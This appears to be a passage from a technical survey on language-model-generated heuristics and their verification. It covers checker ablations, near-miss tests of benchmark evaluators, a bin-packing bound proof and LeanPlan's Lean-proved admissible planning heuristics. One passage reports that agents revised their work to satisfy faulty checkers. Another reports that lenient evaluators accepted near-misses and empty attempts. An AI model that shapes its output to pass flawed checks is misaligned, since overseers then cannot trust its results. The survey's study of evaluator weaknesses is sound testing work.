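| One description, no revision | 47.7% | 22.0% |
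| One description, up to four revisions | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Three descriptions and a majority vote on their answers | 78.0% | 64.3% |
| The same with generated checkers | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| Three descriptions and selection agents | 78.7% | 65.0% |
| Three descriptions, checkers and selection agents | 82.3% | 67.0% |

Most of the improvement came from revising and from trying three descriptions. Adding checkers alone did not help, which Song and Cohen attribute to agents revising their work to satisfy faulty checkers. With Qwen3-Next, the share of problems with at least one correct description among the three fell from 86.3% to 83.7%, which fits this explanation. But it also fell to 84.3% in the version with selection agents and no checkers, so the drop may be chance. The checkers helped only when selection agents could weigh the checkers' votes against the problem text.

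### Testing the checker with known answers

A developer can find out whether a checker works by giving it answers whose correctness is already known. *Veritas* describes four types of test answer:

- a reference solution, which must pass
- an empty attempt, which must fail
- a near-miss, which is wrong in one small respect and must fail
- an equivalent, which differs harmlessly from the reference and must pass.

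The researchers built such answers for 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and bank customers. On 89 tasks, the official evaluator judged every answer correctly. On 33, it rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss, catching only 53% of the near-misses on average. On the other 24, the empty attempt passed its main check. In a benchmark of programming tasks, 36 of 106 evaluators gave full marks to a correct solution after one block of its changes had been removed.

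These results and the audit of Agents' Last Exam described earlier suggest that official evaluators are more often too lenient than too strict. Checkers written by models tended to be too strict. On 33 command-line tasks, the Veritas system's checkers rejected 89% of damaged solutions but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

The next table applies the method to a bin-packing checker, using bins of capacity 10 and items of sizes 4, 6, 5, 3, 7 and 5. Each row is an answer to give the checker, and plus signs join the items in each bin.

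| Answer | Correct result | Fault that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 4+6, 5+5, 3+7 | Accept, 3 bins | Requiring totals below 10 instead of at most 10 |
| 7+3, 5+5, 6+4 | Accept, 3 bins | Comparing the answer with a stored packing |
| 4+6, 5+3, 7, 5 | Accept, 4 bins | Accepting only optimal packings |
| No bins | Reject | Accepting an empty answer |
| 4+6, 5+5, 7 | Reject | Not checking that every item appears |
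| 4+6, 5+5, 3+7, 3 | Reject | Not checking for repeated items |
| 3+3+3, 3+3+3 | Reject | Only counting the entries |
| 4+7, 5+5, 3+6 | Reject | Not checking the capacity |
| 4+6, 5+5, 3+7, with a reported total of 2 | Accept, 3 bins | Trusting the reported total |

The developer should then test the collection of answers by deleting one check at a time from the checker. Without the capacity check, for example, the checker should wrongly accept 4+7, 5+5, 3+6. If deleting a check changes none of the results, the collection needs another near-miss. Veritas also ran its τ²-bench and SWE-bench evaluators three times on the same answers to make sure the results did not change.

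For a new problem, a good starting point is one near-miss for each constraint, meaning an answer that breaks only that constraint, by the smallest possible amount. This takes little time compared with a long search. It cannot reveal a constraint the developer has forgotten, because there will be no near-miss for it.

### Proving a bound

Tests cover a limited number of inputs, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many. For example, best fit always uses fewer than twice the smallest possible number of bins, unless one bin is enough. Suppose it uses B bins of capacity C for items of total size S, with B at least 2. Best fit opens a new bin only when an item fits nowhere else, so the contents of any two bins add up to more than C. Apply this to bins 1 and 2, bins 2 and 3, and so on, ending with bins B and 1. Each bin appears twice in these pairs, so

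2S > BC, and therefore B < 2S/C.

Every packing needs at least S/C bins, which completes the proof.

A skeleton could extend this guarantee to every generated scoring function by offering a new bin only when the item fits in no open one. But the gap rule could then no longer open bins early. On the six items, it would have to put the 3 in with the first 5 and would use four bins instead of three. FunSearch's heuristic FS1 also opens new bins early, and it beat best fit on the lists it was made for. A guarantee of less than double the optimum is not worth this restriction when best fit typically uses only about 5% more bins than the lower bound.

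### Heuristics with machine-checked proofs

Proofs are more useful when another method depends on the property being proved. For example, a planner using the search method A* is certain to find the lowest-cost plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics together with proofs of admissibility in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof.

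Each proof establishes two simpler facts about the heuristic h:

- h(s) = 0 for every state s in which the goal is reached
- h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) whenever an action of cost c leads from state s to state s′.

Together they imply admissibility. For a plan with action costs c₁ to cₙ that leads from s₀ to a goal sₙ, applying the second fact repeatedly gives

h(s₀) ≤ c₁ + h(s₁) ≤ … ≤ c₁ + … + cₙ + h(sₙ) = c₁ + … + cₙ.

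One of the heuristics is for a lift that can travel between any two floors in one move. It adds two actions for every waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for every passenger on board, and one for every floor the lift must visit besides its current one. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and another from floor 3 to floor 2. The heuristic gives 4 actions for the passengers and 2 for the floors, or 6 in total. The true minimum is 7, because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice. No action can lower the estimate by more than one, so the second fact holds.

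A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible, because it never overestimates, but it gives the search no guidance. Pereira and colleagues therefore accepted an admissible heuristic only if it solved at least as many training tasks as the Scorpion planner and examined fewer states in total on the tasks that both solved. The acceptance program also rejected proofs that skipped a step or introduced new assumptions as axioms.

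The model produced an accepted heuristic and proof for each of the 13 types of planning problem in the study. On average, each took 70 minutes and cost $17.30. With five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 348 of 1,170 new tasks, compared with 272 for Scorpion. More than half of this lead came from one type of problem, in which a worker must collect enough spanners before reaching a gate. LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners remain within reach, so the planner can abandon those attempts early. Scorpion solved more tasks on five of the 13 types.

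The proofs do not slow LeanPlan down, because Lean checks them in advance. However, LeanPlan examined states more slowly than Scorpion, and its search took about 1.5 times as long when both planners used the same uninformative heuristic.

The proofs hold only under stated assumptions about the tasks, for example that at most one block lies directly on top of another. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it starts, and rejected three of the 1,170 tasks for not meeting them. The guarantee also relies on software that nobody has proved correct, including Lean's compiler and the code that reads the problem description. If that description omits a rule of the real system, the plan may be optimal for the problem as described but impossible to carry out.
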